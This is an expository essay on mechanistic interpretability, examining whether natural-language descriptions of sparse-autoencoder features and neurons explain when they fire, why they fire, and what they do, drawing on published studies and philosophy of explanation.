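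$$\text{Acc}(E) = P(x_T \mid E), \qquad \text{Fruit}(E) = P(x_I \mid E), \qquad \text{DL}(E) = |E|_B$$

Conciseness is their preferred kind of simplicity in work on SAEs, and lower values are better. The fourth virtue comes from Deutsch, who argues that good explanations are hard to vary. In a Greek myth, winter comes because Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. Other gods with other quarrels would explain winter equally well. The tilt of the earth's axis allows no such substitutions, and it also explains why Australia has winter in July. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit to it raises the value of

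$$hv(E) = \log \text{Acc}(E) - k(E)$$

where $k$ is a measure of complexity.

We have to turn the descriptions into probabilities to apply the formulas. Each description gives the feature a 90/110 chance of firing on the tokens it picks out and a 10/9,890 chance elsewhere. Suppose the later data are 10,000 tokens of computer code with many bracketed digits but no citations. The feature fires on 100 of these tokens, and "digits in" again picks out 110, of which 90 are correct.

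| Virtue (logarithms to base 2) | "in citations" | "digits in" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on prose, $\log \text{Acc}$ | −189 | −189 |
| Description length in bits | 60 | 60 |
| $hv$, with $k$ as description length | −249 | −249 |
| Fruitfulness on code, $\log \text{Fruit}$ | −1,009 | −189 |

The two differ only in fruitfulness. On code, "in citations" scores worse than using no description and assuming a 1% chance everywhere, which would score −808. The $hv$ values are equal because, when $k$ is description length, $hv$ is the negative of the MDL total, apart from a small difference in how the corrections are coded.

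The requirement that a description be hard to vary becomes useful once the data includes the code. Someone could rescue the first description by changing it to "in citations, or digits in in code". But cutting this to "digits in" gives a shorter description that fits equally well, so the rescued version isn't at a maximum. Whether that cut counts as a small edit is debatable, since the framework defines closeness only informally.

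The result also depended on choosing code as the new data. The two descriptions would have tied again on more prose, so what a test of fruitfulness shows depends on the data the researcher chooses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require a valid explanation to give a causal mechanism, which neither description does. By their standards, a description of when a feature fires can be part of an explanation but not a complete one.

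### Shorter codes for whole layers

Researchers have also used description length to choose between SAEs. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending a layer's activity to a friend who already has the SAE's directions. For each token, the sender states which features are active and how strongly. If $L_0$ features are active out of $D$, and each strength takes $B$ bits (a number here, not background knowledge), this takes at most about

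$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

One SAE for GPT-2 had 65 active features out of 25,000. Identifying those features and giving each one's strength in 7 bits takes 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 bits for sending the layer's 768 numbers directly. The comparison somewhat favours the SAE, because it captures only 93% of the variation. A dictionary could instead have a separate entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, with only one entry active at a time. By the same formula this takes about 2,006 bits, although the paper gives 13,993. With either figure, the ordinary SAE has the shortest code of the three.

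The method gave sensible results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes that reconstructed the images equally well. When many features were active, they represented small fragments of digits. When very few were active, they represented whole digits, as if the SAE had memorised examples. The features of the SAE with the shortest code represented pen strokes, which many digits share.

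Minimising description length can also stop an SAE from splitting its features needlessly. Suppose two concepts each occur on 10% of tokens, independently of each other. An SAE can use two features, one for each concept, or three features, for the first concept alone, the second alone and both together. The three-feature version has fewer active features on average (0.19 instead of 0.20), so researchers who only minimise activity would prefer it. But its code is longer, at 0.954 bits per token instead of 0.938. If the concepts nearly always occur together, the third feature shortens the code, which seems right because the combination is then worth a feature of its own.

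Later work applies the same principle to different objects. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) groups directions into blocks that switch on together. For the vision model DINOv3, this gave shorter codes than a standard SAE, with the best results at two to four directions per block. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a network's parameters into pieces and looks for the smallest set that matters on each input. It acknowledges that this is only a proxy, because a short list of parameters isn't the same as a short account of the computation they perform.

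None of these lengths measures how well anyone understands a feature. The friend learns from the 1,405 bits that feature 12,040, say, is active at a certain strength, but someone still has to find out what that feature responds to. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that putting activations into ordinary language is a further step. A good code makes that step easier by dividing the layer's activity into parts that people can interpret separately.

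### Shorter proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a stricter way to connect brevity with understanding. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They then wrote programs that use a network's weights to calculate its guaranteed minimum accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs. Each calculation serves as a proof, and its length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

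| Proof | What it uses about the network | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | nothing, it runs every input | $2^{47}$ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | the computation splits into three paths, and the order of the numbers hardly matters | $2^{25}$ | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | the network attends most to the largest number and copies it | $2^{21}$ | 0.702 |

The best sub-cubic proof is about 67 million times shorter than a brute-force proof. It can skip so many cases because the team had worked out the network's mechanism. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, and the network copies what it attends to. Across the 102 kinds of proof the team tried, shorter ones tended to leave less of the network unexplained.

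The guarantees also got weaker, so a proof's length has to be judged together with its bound, the minimum accuracy it guarantees. An empty proof is the shortest possible, but its bound is zero. Among proofs of similar length, the bound was higher for networks whose attention was closer to the simple account. Compact proofs are a better test than a count of bits on a sample because the bound covers every input, so a correlate that holds only on familiar inputs can't produce a good bound.

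The method has so far worked on networks far simpler than a language model. Even on those networks, Gross and colleagues ran into trouble when they simplified several matrices separately. The errors were small, but the proof had to assume that they combined in the worst possible way, and the guarantee became worthless. In practice the errors mostly didn't add up, but the team suspects that there is often no short reason for this, or at least none that a person could follow. In 2025, Ayonrinde and Jaburi still described extending compact proofs to much larger models as an open problem.

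### Simple versions that fail on new data

A simplified network can closely match the original on familiar inputs but fail to match it on new kinds of input. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this on small transformers trained to close nested brackets in the right order. In networks with 32 dimensions, they simplified the vectors that determine which earlier brackets the second layer attends to by keeping only the directions in which these vectors varied most. With four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data.

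On new patterns, the original network was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. The simplification had kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, and lost finer distinctions that the network needed for unfamiliar patterns. Anyone who studied only the four directions would have concluded that the network generalised worse than it did. Another simplification, in which each position attends to a single earlier bracket, matched the original on most tests but did slightly better on brackets nested more deeply than in training, so anyone who relied on it would have overestimated how well the network generalised to deeper nesting.

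Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in networks trained to complete Java code. One part of a network seemed to copy words from earlier in the program. When they simplified that part, the network's predictions on repeated words agreed with the original's 75% of the time on Java, and as little as 61% of the time on programming languages it hadn't seen in training. The gaps were smaller for spaces and keywords, which can often be predicted from the nearby text.

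These 2024 results are for small networks, and simplifying a network isn't the same as describing a feature in words. But in 2026 van der Ben and colleagues found a related problem for descriptions: the ranking of features by score changed between collections of general text. Friedman and colleagues suggest that simplifying on more varied data might narrow the gaps. It may not close them, because a direction that varies little can still be important on rare inputs, and shortening an account by keeping what matters most on average tends to drop such directions first.

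### When there is no short description

Some features may have no short description. There are at most $2^{60}$ texts of 60 bits, but about $2^{803}$ ways for a feature to fire on 100 of 10,000 tokens, so almost none of these patterns has an exact 60-bit description. The patterns in a trained network aren't chosen at random, and most are probably far more regular than that, but nothing guarantees that all of them are. OpenAI gave a milder caveat, that some neurons may stand for concepts people have no words for. A better vocabulary would solve that problem, but it wouldn't shorten the description of a feature that depends on a thousand unrelated exceptions.

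The network that computes such a feature is still an exact description of it. GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, which take about two billion bits at 16 bits each. The corrections to "digits in" add about 0.02 bits per token, so after roughly 100 billion tokens they would take more space than the network. Under MDL, the network would then be the better description of its own feature, even if a person could learn very little from it.

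### Useful falsehoods

Since exact descriptions can be too long to use, people may have to accept short ones that are partly false. Like de Regt, the philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that this need not prevent understanding. Her example is the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature:

$$pV = nRT$$

Here $n$ is the amount of gas and $R$ is a constant. The law treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. This is false of every real gas, yet physicists use the law to understand how gases behave. According to Wilkenfeld, Khalifa disagrees that the example shows this, and he finds it at least moderately convincing that the false parts play no role in the understanding.

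In *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), Angela Potochnik argues that because the world is too complex for anyone to grasp whole, scientists use idealisations to bring out particular causal patterns, deliberately omitting or distorting other causes. Her account distinguishes the two descriptions better than counting bits does. Each is wrong about 30 of the 10,000 tokens, but "digits in" identifies something that the firing depends on, while "in citations" identifies only something that usually comes with it. "Digits in" could therefore be a useful idealisation, but "in citations" is mistaken about the cause.

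Wilkenfeld (2017) argues in *Muddy understanding* that accuracy and intelligibility are separate measures, and that improving either one improves a person's understanding. On this view, a full record of the network's calculations is more accurate, but a short description can still give a person a better understanding because it is more intelligible, even though it contains errors.

A false description is much safer to use when its reader knows what it leaves out. Physicists know where the gas law fails and why. At high pressure, for example, the molecules are so close together that their size and attraction matter. But examining the four directions that Friedman's team kept would not have shown a reader that the simplified networks would fail on new bracket patterns.

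For "digits in", the 183 bits of corrections identify the mistakes in one sample but not what they have in common. Suppose a researcher looks at the 20 false alarms and finds that all of them are years, while none of the correct tokens are. Adding " not years" to the description takes 50 bits and replaces 72 bits of corrections. This reduces the total only from 243 bits to 221, but she now expects the feature to stay inactive when a new text has a year in brackets.

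## Does predicting when a feature fires tell us what it does?

Knowing exactly which digits in brackets activate a feature doesn't show what the network does with the activation. OpenAI gave the same warning about its neuron descriptions in 2023, and researchers have since measured the problem. In their experiments, a description of when a feature fires often gives a fair idea of its effect on the output, but it fails too often to rely on in a particular case.

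### Four claims about one feature

A feature that fires on the word "Reserve" in "Federal Reserve", the name of the American central bank, could work in at least two ways. The network could pass the previous word forward and activate the feature if that word is "Federal". Or its earlier layers could detect the document's topic and activate the feature on "Reserve" if the topic is economics. Economics articles seldom mention nature reserves, and articles about birds seldom mention the central bank, so in ordinary text the two mechanisms give nearly the same activations and a simulation score can't distinguish them.

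Editing the text can show whether the feature depends on the previous word or on the topic. If it activates on "Reserve" when an article about birds says "The warden closed the Federal Reserve to walkers during the nesting season", it depends on the previous word. If it activates on a mention of a nature reserve in an article about inflation, it depends on the topic. But these edits don't show how later layers use the activation. Those layers might not use it at all, or they might use it to predict "Chair" as the next word or to keep the rest of the article on interest rates.

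So a researcher could make four different claims about this feature, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| When it fires | on "Reserve" in economics articles | compare predicted and actual activations on ordinary text |
| Why it fires | because the previous word is "Federal" | edit the text, or trace the activation back through earlier layers |
| Whether the network uses it | later layers respond to the activation | change the activation and see whether the output changes |
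| What job it does | it makes "Chair" more likely as the next word | predict which outputs will change and which won't, then change the activation |

A simulation score is direct evidence only about when the feature fires. Correctly predicting how the feature responds to edited text adds evidence about why it fires.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw a similar distinction for whole networks. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the network's internal steps. In their definition, an explanation $E$ implies certain activations $\mathbf{s}_i$ at each layer $i$. It is explanatorily faithful over a distribution of texts $D$ to the extent that

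$$\mathbf{s}_i \approx \mathbf{x}_i \quad \text{for every layer } i \text{ and texts from } D$$

where $\mathbf{x}_i$ are the network's real activations.

A high simulation score shows only that a feature's description gives roughly the same activations as the layers that lead up to the feature. Although an activation is internal to the network, it is the output of those layers, so matching it doesn't show that the description faithfully explains how they compute it.

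Even a match at every layer may not show why a feature fires. A network that activates the "Reserve" feature based on the previous word may still represent the topic for other purposes. An explanation based on the topic could then match activations throughout the network on ordinary text and still be wrong about the cause. To test the explanation, someone would have to change the network's representation of the topic and see whether the feature's activation changes.

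*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the history of neuroscience to separate the later claims, first distinguishing information that a system represents from information that it uses. Researchers can tell what category of object a person is looking at from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. To show that a network uses some information, researchers usually remove or change it and check whether later computations change as expected.

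If switching off a part changes behavior, the part is causally relevant, but we still don't know what it does. When researchers temporarily silence a certain region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird immediately sings worse. After permanent damage to the same region, its singing recovers. The temporary silencing seems to disturb other circuits as well, so its effect doesn't show what the region itself contributes. In neural networks, switching off a part can also understate its importance. When researchers switch off attention heads, which move information between tokens, later parts of the network partly make up for the loss, so a small effect doesn't prove that a part is unimportant.

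Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a part is supposed to perform and deriving predictions from it. If the "Reserve" feature only helps to predict "Chair", changing it should affect the next word and little else. If it keeps the article on interest rates, the effect should also appear several sentences later. After finding the roles of several parts, researchers still have to work out how those parts depend on one another. According to *Causality is Key* (Joshi and colleagues, 2026), any such experiment supports only claims about the effect of an intervention across the prompts that the researchers tried.

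### Testing the trigger

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people can predict how editing an image changes the activation of a unit in an image classifier. They showed people artificial images designed to activate the unit as strongly as possible. They then showed them a new image with a square patch in one of two places and asked which placement changed the unit's activation more. People were right about two-thirds of the time, compared with 60% for those who had seen no example images. Ordinary photographs that activated the unit helped about as much as the artificial images. So examples of what activates a unit teach people only a little about why it fires.

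The most thorough early test for language models is *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), in which Jing Huang and colleagues checked OpenAI's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had a simulation score of at least 0.8, which counts as excellent on OpenAI's own test.

They looked for two kinds of mistake. To find words on which a neuron should fire but doesn't, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and write a sentence around each. To find firings that the description leaves out, they searched a large collection of text for whatever activated the neuron, and had the language model judge whether it fitted the description. From these they calculated

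$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct predictions of firing}}{\text{all predictions of firing}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct predictions of firing}}{\text{all firings tested}}$$

Average precision was 0.64, so about a third of the predicted firings didn't happen. Average recall was 0.50, so the descriptions missed half of the firings that did. A neuron described as responding to days of the week didn't fire on a sentence about Thursday but fired on one about Philadelphia. Another neuron, described as responding to words like "negligible" and "minor", also fired on "drastic" and "major".

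The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.56. It was zero when the team paired descriptions with random neurons, so the descriptions did contain information about their neurons. But the F1 scores had a correlation of only 0.1 with the original simulation scores, partly because all 300 simulation scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens correlations. Even so, descriptions with simulation scores near 0.95 could hardly be expected to get higher F1 scores than those near 0.82.

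Huang and colleagues explain how a bad description can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the description covers is wrong, so its precision is 0.5. But OpenAI's test used just ten excerpts, and the mistake shows up only if "2001" appears in one of them. If a share $q$ of excerpts contains "2001", the chance that at least one of ten does is

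$$1 - (1-q)^{10}$$

which is about 0.1% when $q$ is one in 10,000. In the other 99.9% of cases, the description can score 1. By choosing test words from the description itself, Huang and colleagues made sure that "2001" would come up.

### Swapping activations between prompts

The same team then tested whether the network uses the neurons as their descriptions suggest. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, replacing its value on this prompt with its value on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. This replacement is called an interchange intervention. If the answer does change to 2001, the neuron is a causal mediator, meaning that the year affects the answer through it.

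Let $M(b)$ be the network's answer to a prompt $b$, and let $M_{N \leftarrow N(s)}(b)$ be its answer to $b$ when a set of neurons $N$ has the values it takes on another prompt $s$. In the year task, the measure of success is

$$\text{share of pairs } (b, s) \text{ for which } M_{N \leftarrow N(s)}(b) = M(s)$$

Huang and colleagues chose numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together cover about 80,000 of OpenAI's descriptions. They wrote two tasks for each, such as converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb into the past tense, or naming a country's capital. They swapped single neurons, and also groups of neurons with similar descriptions, because a network may spread a concept over many neurons.

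On most tasks, swapping the neurons whose descriptions mentioned the concept had about as much effect as swapping random neurons. Swapping neurons described as responding to numbers had more effect than swapping random ones, but far less than swapping neurons the team had selected by checking which ones were active on words for the concept and inactive on other words.

The team chose the third group purely by when the neurons fire, and in the first layer the top fifth of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect. So knowing when these neurons fire helped find the ones the network uses. OpenAI's descriptions failed at least partly because they described the firing inaccurately.

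The experiment was also a hard test for descriptions of individual neurons. The team found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer as predicted, and even the effective groups contained hundreds of neurons. If a neuron contributes 1% of the information about a year, changing it would not produce the predicted answer, even if its description were perfect. SAE features may be fairer test cases, since researchers train SAEs to bring scattered information together.

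### Descriptions based on the output

Researchers have also described features in newer models, and SAE features, by their effects on the network's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that fires mainly in sentences about competition in business and finance. When the feature is amplified, the network writes about war. We couldn't predict either fact from the other, but they make sense together because the feature seems to prepare the network to write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

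The team compared three ways to describe a feature. The usual way gives a language model the passages that activate the feature most. A second starts from the feature's direction $\mathbf{v}_f$ and applies the matrix $W_U$ with which the network turns its last layer's activity into a number for every token:

$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v}_f)$$

LayerNorm is a standard rescaling step. The largest values in $\mathbf{w}$ belong to the tokens that the feature would promote most if it acted directly on the output. A language model writes a description from the tokens with the largest and smallest values. The third way holds the feature at a high value on 32 short prompts and records which tokens become more or less likely.

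They tested the descriptions on about 12,000 SAE features and neurons from four models. In the input test, a language model reads a description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the first five activate the feature more on average. In the output test, the network continues openings such as "I think" while they amplify the feature, and they repeat this for two random features. Another language model reads the description and picks which of the three sets of texts came from amplifying the described feature, so guessing succeeds a third of the time.

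Descriptions based on activating passages usually did better on the input test, and those based on the output did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combining all three kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both. Neuron descriptions chosen for their high simulation scores also did best on the input test but worse than descriptions based on the output on the output test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also cite Paulo and colleagues' earlier finding that several scores for predicting activations correlate negatively with a score based on interventions. Choosing features by how well a simulator predicts them could therefore favour features whose effects are harder to describe.

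To see how far the two kinds of description differ, the team compared them by hand for 100 features of Gemma 2:

| Relation between the two descriptions | Share |
|---|---|
| They match | 41% |
| They cover different aspects that fit together, as with "trade war" | 23% |
| The output description is a more general version of the input description | 23% |
| They have no clear relation | 13% |

These features had descriptions that passed both tests, so the 41% probably overstates the agreement among features in general. But only 13% of the pairs were unrelated, so for most of these features, knowing when they fired would have given at least a hint of what they did.

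Some features are predictable only because they never seem to fire. In some SAEs for Gemma 2, up to 29% of features were "dead", meaning that nothing in the sample text activated them, so the description "never fires" predicts them perfectly on that sample. But when researchers built prompts from the tokens each dead feature promotes, they activated 62% of the dead features in the main stream of activity between layers and 9% of those in another part of the network. A description can therefore make no errors on a sample and still miss what activates a feature and what the feature does. Most of the successful prompts were a single token after the marker that opens a text, so the results don't show that these features matter in normal writing.

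The output test also has a weakness, because it forces a feature to an unusually high value. A feature that makes the network write about war at that value may have a much subtler effect at its normal strength. The test shows what a feature can do to the output, which is useful for steering, but it doesn't establish what the feature does in ordinary text.

### Features that follow the input and features that shape the output

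Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, asked whether the same features do both. They took 100 random features from every layer of two sizes of Gemma 2, or 6,800 in all. For each feature, they used the matrix $W_U$ to find the 20 tokens that its direction points to most strongly, which we can call $\ell$. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activations that fall on these tokens:

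$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

Here $T$ is the set of tokens with the highest activation in each example sentence. For the output score, the team amplified the feature after the words "In my experience," and measured how much this promoted the most likely token in $\ell$. If that token has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, then

$$S_{\text{out}} = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p \;\Big|_{\text{amplified}} - \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p \;\Big|_{\text{normal}}$$

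Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the network, input scores tended to be high and output scores near zero, while the reverse held in the last third. Middle layers scored low on both. A feature in layer 8 that fires on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Strongly amplifying it made the network repeat "school", as if the last word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

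Predictable features can still have an effect. The input score measures whether a feature fires on the same tokens that its direction points to, not whether anyone can predict its firing. The hair feature might fire reliably on phrases like "she brushed her long", just before the word "hair". A simulator could then predict it very well, though its input score would still be zero. But Arad and colleagues' result shows that the words a feature fires on are a poor guide to the words it promotes, especially in late layers.

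They also used the output score to improve steering. Features with low output scores steered badly, and after the team removed them, the average number of intended words in the steered texts rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. This comparison somewhat favours the score, because the team measured success with the same 20 tokens. On AxBench, an independent benchmark for steering, filtering raised the result from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. The team reports a two- to threefold improvement there, but this is relative to weaker SAE results that other researchers had published. Asking for the concept in the prompt still did much better, at about 1.07.

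A feature ranking made for steering isn't always reliable either. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that steering with more of the top-ranked features didn't consistently improve the results, because some of those features had little effect or shifted the output in the wrong direction.

### Do better predictions also describe the effect better?

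*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to check whether predicting when a feature fires tells us what it does, because the team improved a model's feature descriptions using activations alone. The model receives a feature's direction and writes several descriptions. Another model writes sentences from each description, and the team measures how strongly those sentences activate the feature in the target network. Training then favours the descriptions whose sentences activate the feature most strongly. It doesn't reward a description for matching what the feature does to the output.

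He and colleagues evaluated the results on 300 new features per layer, using the input and output tests from Gur-Arieh and colleagues. The table shows the percentage of Neuronpedia's default descriptions and of the trained descriptions that passed.

| Network and layer | Input test, default | Input test, trained | Output test, default | Output test, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 62.7 | 77.3 | 62.7 | 71.0 |
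| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 70.3 | 84.3 | 57.3 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 49.0 | 68.0 | 69.3 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 56.0 | 77.7 | 69.0 | 77.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 67.3 | 82.7 | 64.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 38.3 | 51.0 | 33.0 | 38.3 |

The trained descriptions gained about 16 points on the input test and 8 on the output test, averaged over the six layers. So descriptions that better explain when a feature fires also tend to better explain what it does, but the second improvement is only about half as large.

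Even this conclusion may be too strong, because the describing model receives the feature's direction, which contains information about the output, and it might use that information whatever the training rewards. Comparing training stages avoids this problem, because the model receives the direction at every stage. In layer 15 of Llama 3.1, the first round of training on activations raised the input score by 20 points and the output score by 5.

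The two aims can also conflict. When He and colleagues let the model choose among ten candidate descriptions during training instead of two, its descriptions became better at producing text that activates the feature, but the output score steadily fell. Their explanation is that selecting for the strongest activation favours narrow descriptions full of specific trigger words, which leave out the feature's broader meaning.

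The gap between the input and output scores is widest late in the network. In Gemma 2 9B, the input score stayed above 80% from 70% to 90% of the way through the layers, but the output score kept falling and was lowest at the end. Arad and colleagues found that late features have the most direct effect on the next word in the same network. So accurate descriptions of when features fire seem to be least informative about their effects in the layers where those effects are most direct.

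### Labels, firing and steering in single cases

Averages like these don't show the different ways a label can mislead. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined individual features of Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs for all 32 layers. Some features behaved as their labels suggested. One labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying it changed the continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee.

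Another feature has the label "references to coffee" but fires on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". The team gave the network the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The network normally continued with "coffin", but when the team strongly suppressed the feature, it used "casket" instead. The feature's firing did indicate its effect, and only the label was wrong. Checking the label on a few passages about funerals would have revealed the mistake without any steering.

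Sometimes, though, the label fits what the feature fires on but doesn't predict what steering will do. When asked for its favourite sport, the network switched its answer from baseball to soccer when the only tennis feature in layer 16 was amplified slightly, and to tennis only when the feature was amplified more. A feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" fires on "Racing Pigeon", but amplifying it made the network name the American robin as an example of a bird, at every strength the team tried. Three features in different layers were all labelled "references to coffee", but they fired differently and had different effects.

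Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that these are selected examples, which don't show how common such failures are. The team also used a single random seed, so another sample of text might have mentioned tennis sooner. They conclude that researchers should prioritize a feature's effect on the output, and cite Anthropic's work on its Claude 3 Sonnet model. In that work, a quick estimate of a feature's effect on the output matched the result of switching the feature off much more closely than the feature's activation did.

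### Putting the predictions back into the network

If descriptions captured everything that matters about the features, researchers could replace the real activations with predicted ones and the network would behave as before. OpenAI's ablation scoring did this for one neuron at a time. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) of EleutherAI tried it for a whole set of features at once. They replaced part of one layer with a wider network whose units are rarely active, and had a language model describe each unit. They then used a simulator to predict the units' activations from the descriptions, and passed these predictions to the rest of the network.

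The network's next-word predictions worsened about as much as when the team replaced that part's output with zeros. The team got a similar result with an SAE. The descriptions therefore preserved almost nothing of what the layer contributes, although such descriptions help predict single features.

Rare false alarms can cause this. Suppose an SAE has 131,000 features, of which 60 are active on a token. If a simulator wrongly predicts firing for one in a thousand inactive features, it adds about 131 false activations to the 60 real ones. Most of the layer's predicted activations would then be wrong, even though the error rate looks excellent for any one feature.

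Failing this experiment shows that descriptions can score well on separate features without together explaining the layer. But the test is severe, and failing it doesn't show that the descriptions misidentify what each feature does, just as a person can know that a gear turns the minute hand and still be unable to build a working clock.

### Features of the activations or features of the network?

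A more basic worry, which Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) raise in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, is that the features may not be units that the network uses. Methods such as SAEs look for structure in a layer's activations. Some of that structure comes from the text and would be there even if no later layer used it. The methods may therefore find features that summarise the activations well but that the network's computations don't rely on.

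SAEs found features in Heap and colleagues' random networks, but those features clearly had no use, since the networks had learned nothing. A trained network could also contain unused features. Hu and colleagues add that SAEs trained separately on the same network often find different individual features, while the larger spaces these features lie in are more stable. If the network computed with one particular set of features, we might expect separate SAEs to find that set more often.

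One reply is that steering works. When researchers amplify a coffee feature, the network writes about coffee, so later layers must respond to that direction. This is good evidence that the direction affects the output, but weaker evidence that the feature is one of the network's own units. Suppose the network uses two separate directions, one for hot drinks and one for plants that people farm. A direction halfway between them might fire on coffee, and amplifying it might produce text about coffee, even though no part of the network uses it as a unit.

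Researchers can also train an SAE so that the network's final predictions stay the same when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activity. This rewards the SAE less for keeping structure that later layers ignore, but two different sets of features may preserve the predictions equally well. Researchers can instead split up the network's parameters, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* does. This approach starts from the network's computations, so the worry applies less directly, though someone still has to describe the pieces.

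A high simulation score doesn't show that the network uses a feature, because a description can predict the feature equally well whether or not the network uses it. The score is still worth something, since even an unused feature can be a real and predictable feature of the activations, and useful for finding passages on some subject.

### When a description of the input is enough

For some interventions, it is enough to know when a feature fires. Setting an SAE feature to zero changes the layer's activity on a token $x$ by

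$$-f_i(x)\,d_i$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the feature's activation and $d_i$ its direction. Wherever the feature is inactive, this is zero and nothing changes. So if a feature really fires only on words about coffee, removing it can't affect a text without any such words. A description of the firing limits where the side effects can occur, although it doesn't predict what they will be.

Amplification has no such limit, because it adds the feature's direction to tokens where the feature is normally inactive. Someone who wants to amplify a feature therefore needs evidence about its effect, even with a perfect description of when it fires. Gathering this evidence can take little compute. Arad and colleagues' output score takes one run of the network per feature, and listing the tokens that a direction promotes takes a single matrix multiplication.

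Descriptions of what a feature fires on are also more useful for changing how the network processes its input. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, first-layer neurons that fired on the right words carried much of the information that later layers needed. Near the output, features are more likely to promote words other than the ones they fire on.

In all these cases, the description has to be accurate about weak and unusual firings as well as typical ones. This accuracy also matters when people use feature labels in safety assessments. The feature labeled "references to coffee" also fires on "coffin", so removing it could change a funeral notice, even though someone who trusted the label would expect the notice to stay the same.

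## Who understands when only a language model can predict the feature?

Anyone who reads a few passages about funerals can correct the label of the "coffin" feature, but the unnamed feature has no label. A language model that has read fifty marked passages predicts the unnamed feature's activations with a correlation of 0.9, but nobody can say what the model has picked up. Suppose people who study the same passages do no better than chance on new ones. Then perhaps the language model understands the feature, or the researcher who relies on its predictions does, or the two do together, or nobody does.

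### A theory of the feature or a copy of it

The simulator could be predicting the feature's activations in at least two ways. It may have inferred a rule for when the feature fires, even if it can't express the rule in words that people can use. Or it may have a similar feature of its own. Language models learn from much the same text, so two of them could easily represent the same pattern.

Philosophers of mind disagree in a similar way about how people predict one another. According to the "theory theory", people apply a largely unspoken theory of how beliefs, wishes and feelings lead to actions. According to simulation theory, which Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed separately in 1986, people imagine how they would react in the other person's place and expect the same reaction from that person. Alvin Goldman illustrates this with a question that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky put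 to their subjects. Two men arrive at an airport half an hour late for different flights. One flight left on time, but the other was delayed and left only five minutes ago. Who is more upset? About 96% chose the man who had just missed his plane. They could all imagine being in his place, even though few can have had a theory of near misses.

Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols looked for evidence against simulation theory in people's mistaken predictions of behavior. In an experiment by Ellen Langer, people who had picked their own lottery ticket wanted almost nine dollars on average to sell it, while people who had received a ticket at random wanted about two. Most people who hear about the experiment don't expect this difference. Stich and Nichols argue that if people predicted by running their own minds, they should expect it, since their own minds would produce the same effect. Defenders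 of simulation theory reply that imagining a choice differs from making one.

For a language model, predicting by simulation would mean reporting where its own similar feature fires. If $g_t$ is the activation of that feature on token $t$ and the model's prediction is $p_t = c\,g_t$ for some positive constant $c$, then

$$\text{corr}(p, a) = \text{corr}(g, a)$$

where $a$ is the activation of the unnamed feature. In that case, the score of 0.9 measures how alike the two features are. The fifty passages would only have shown the simulator which of its own features to consult.

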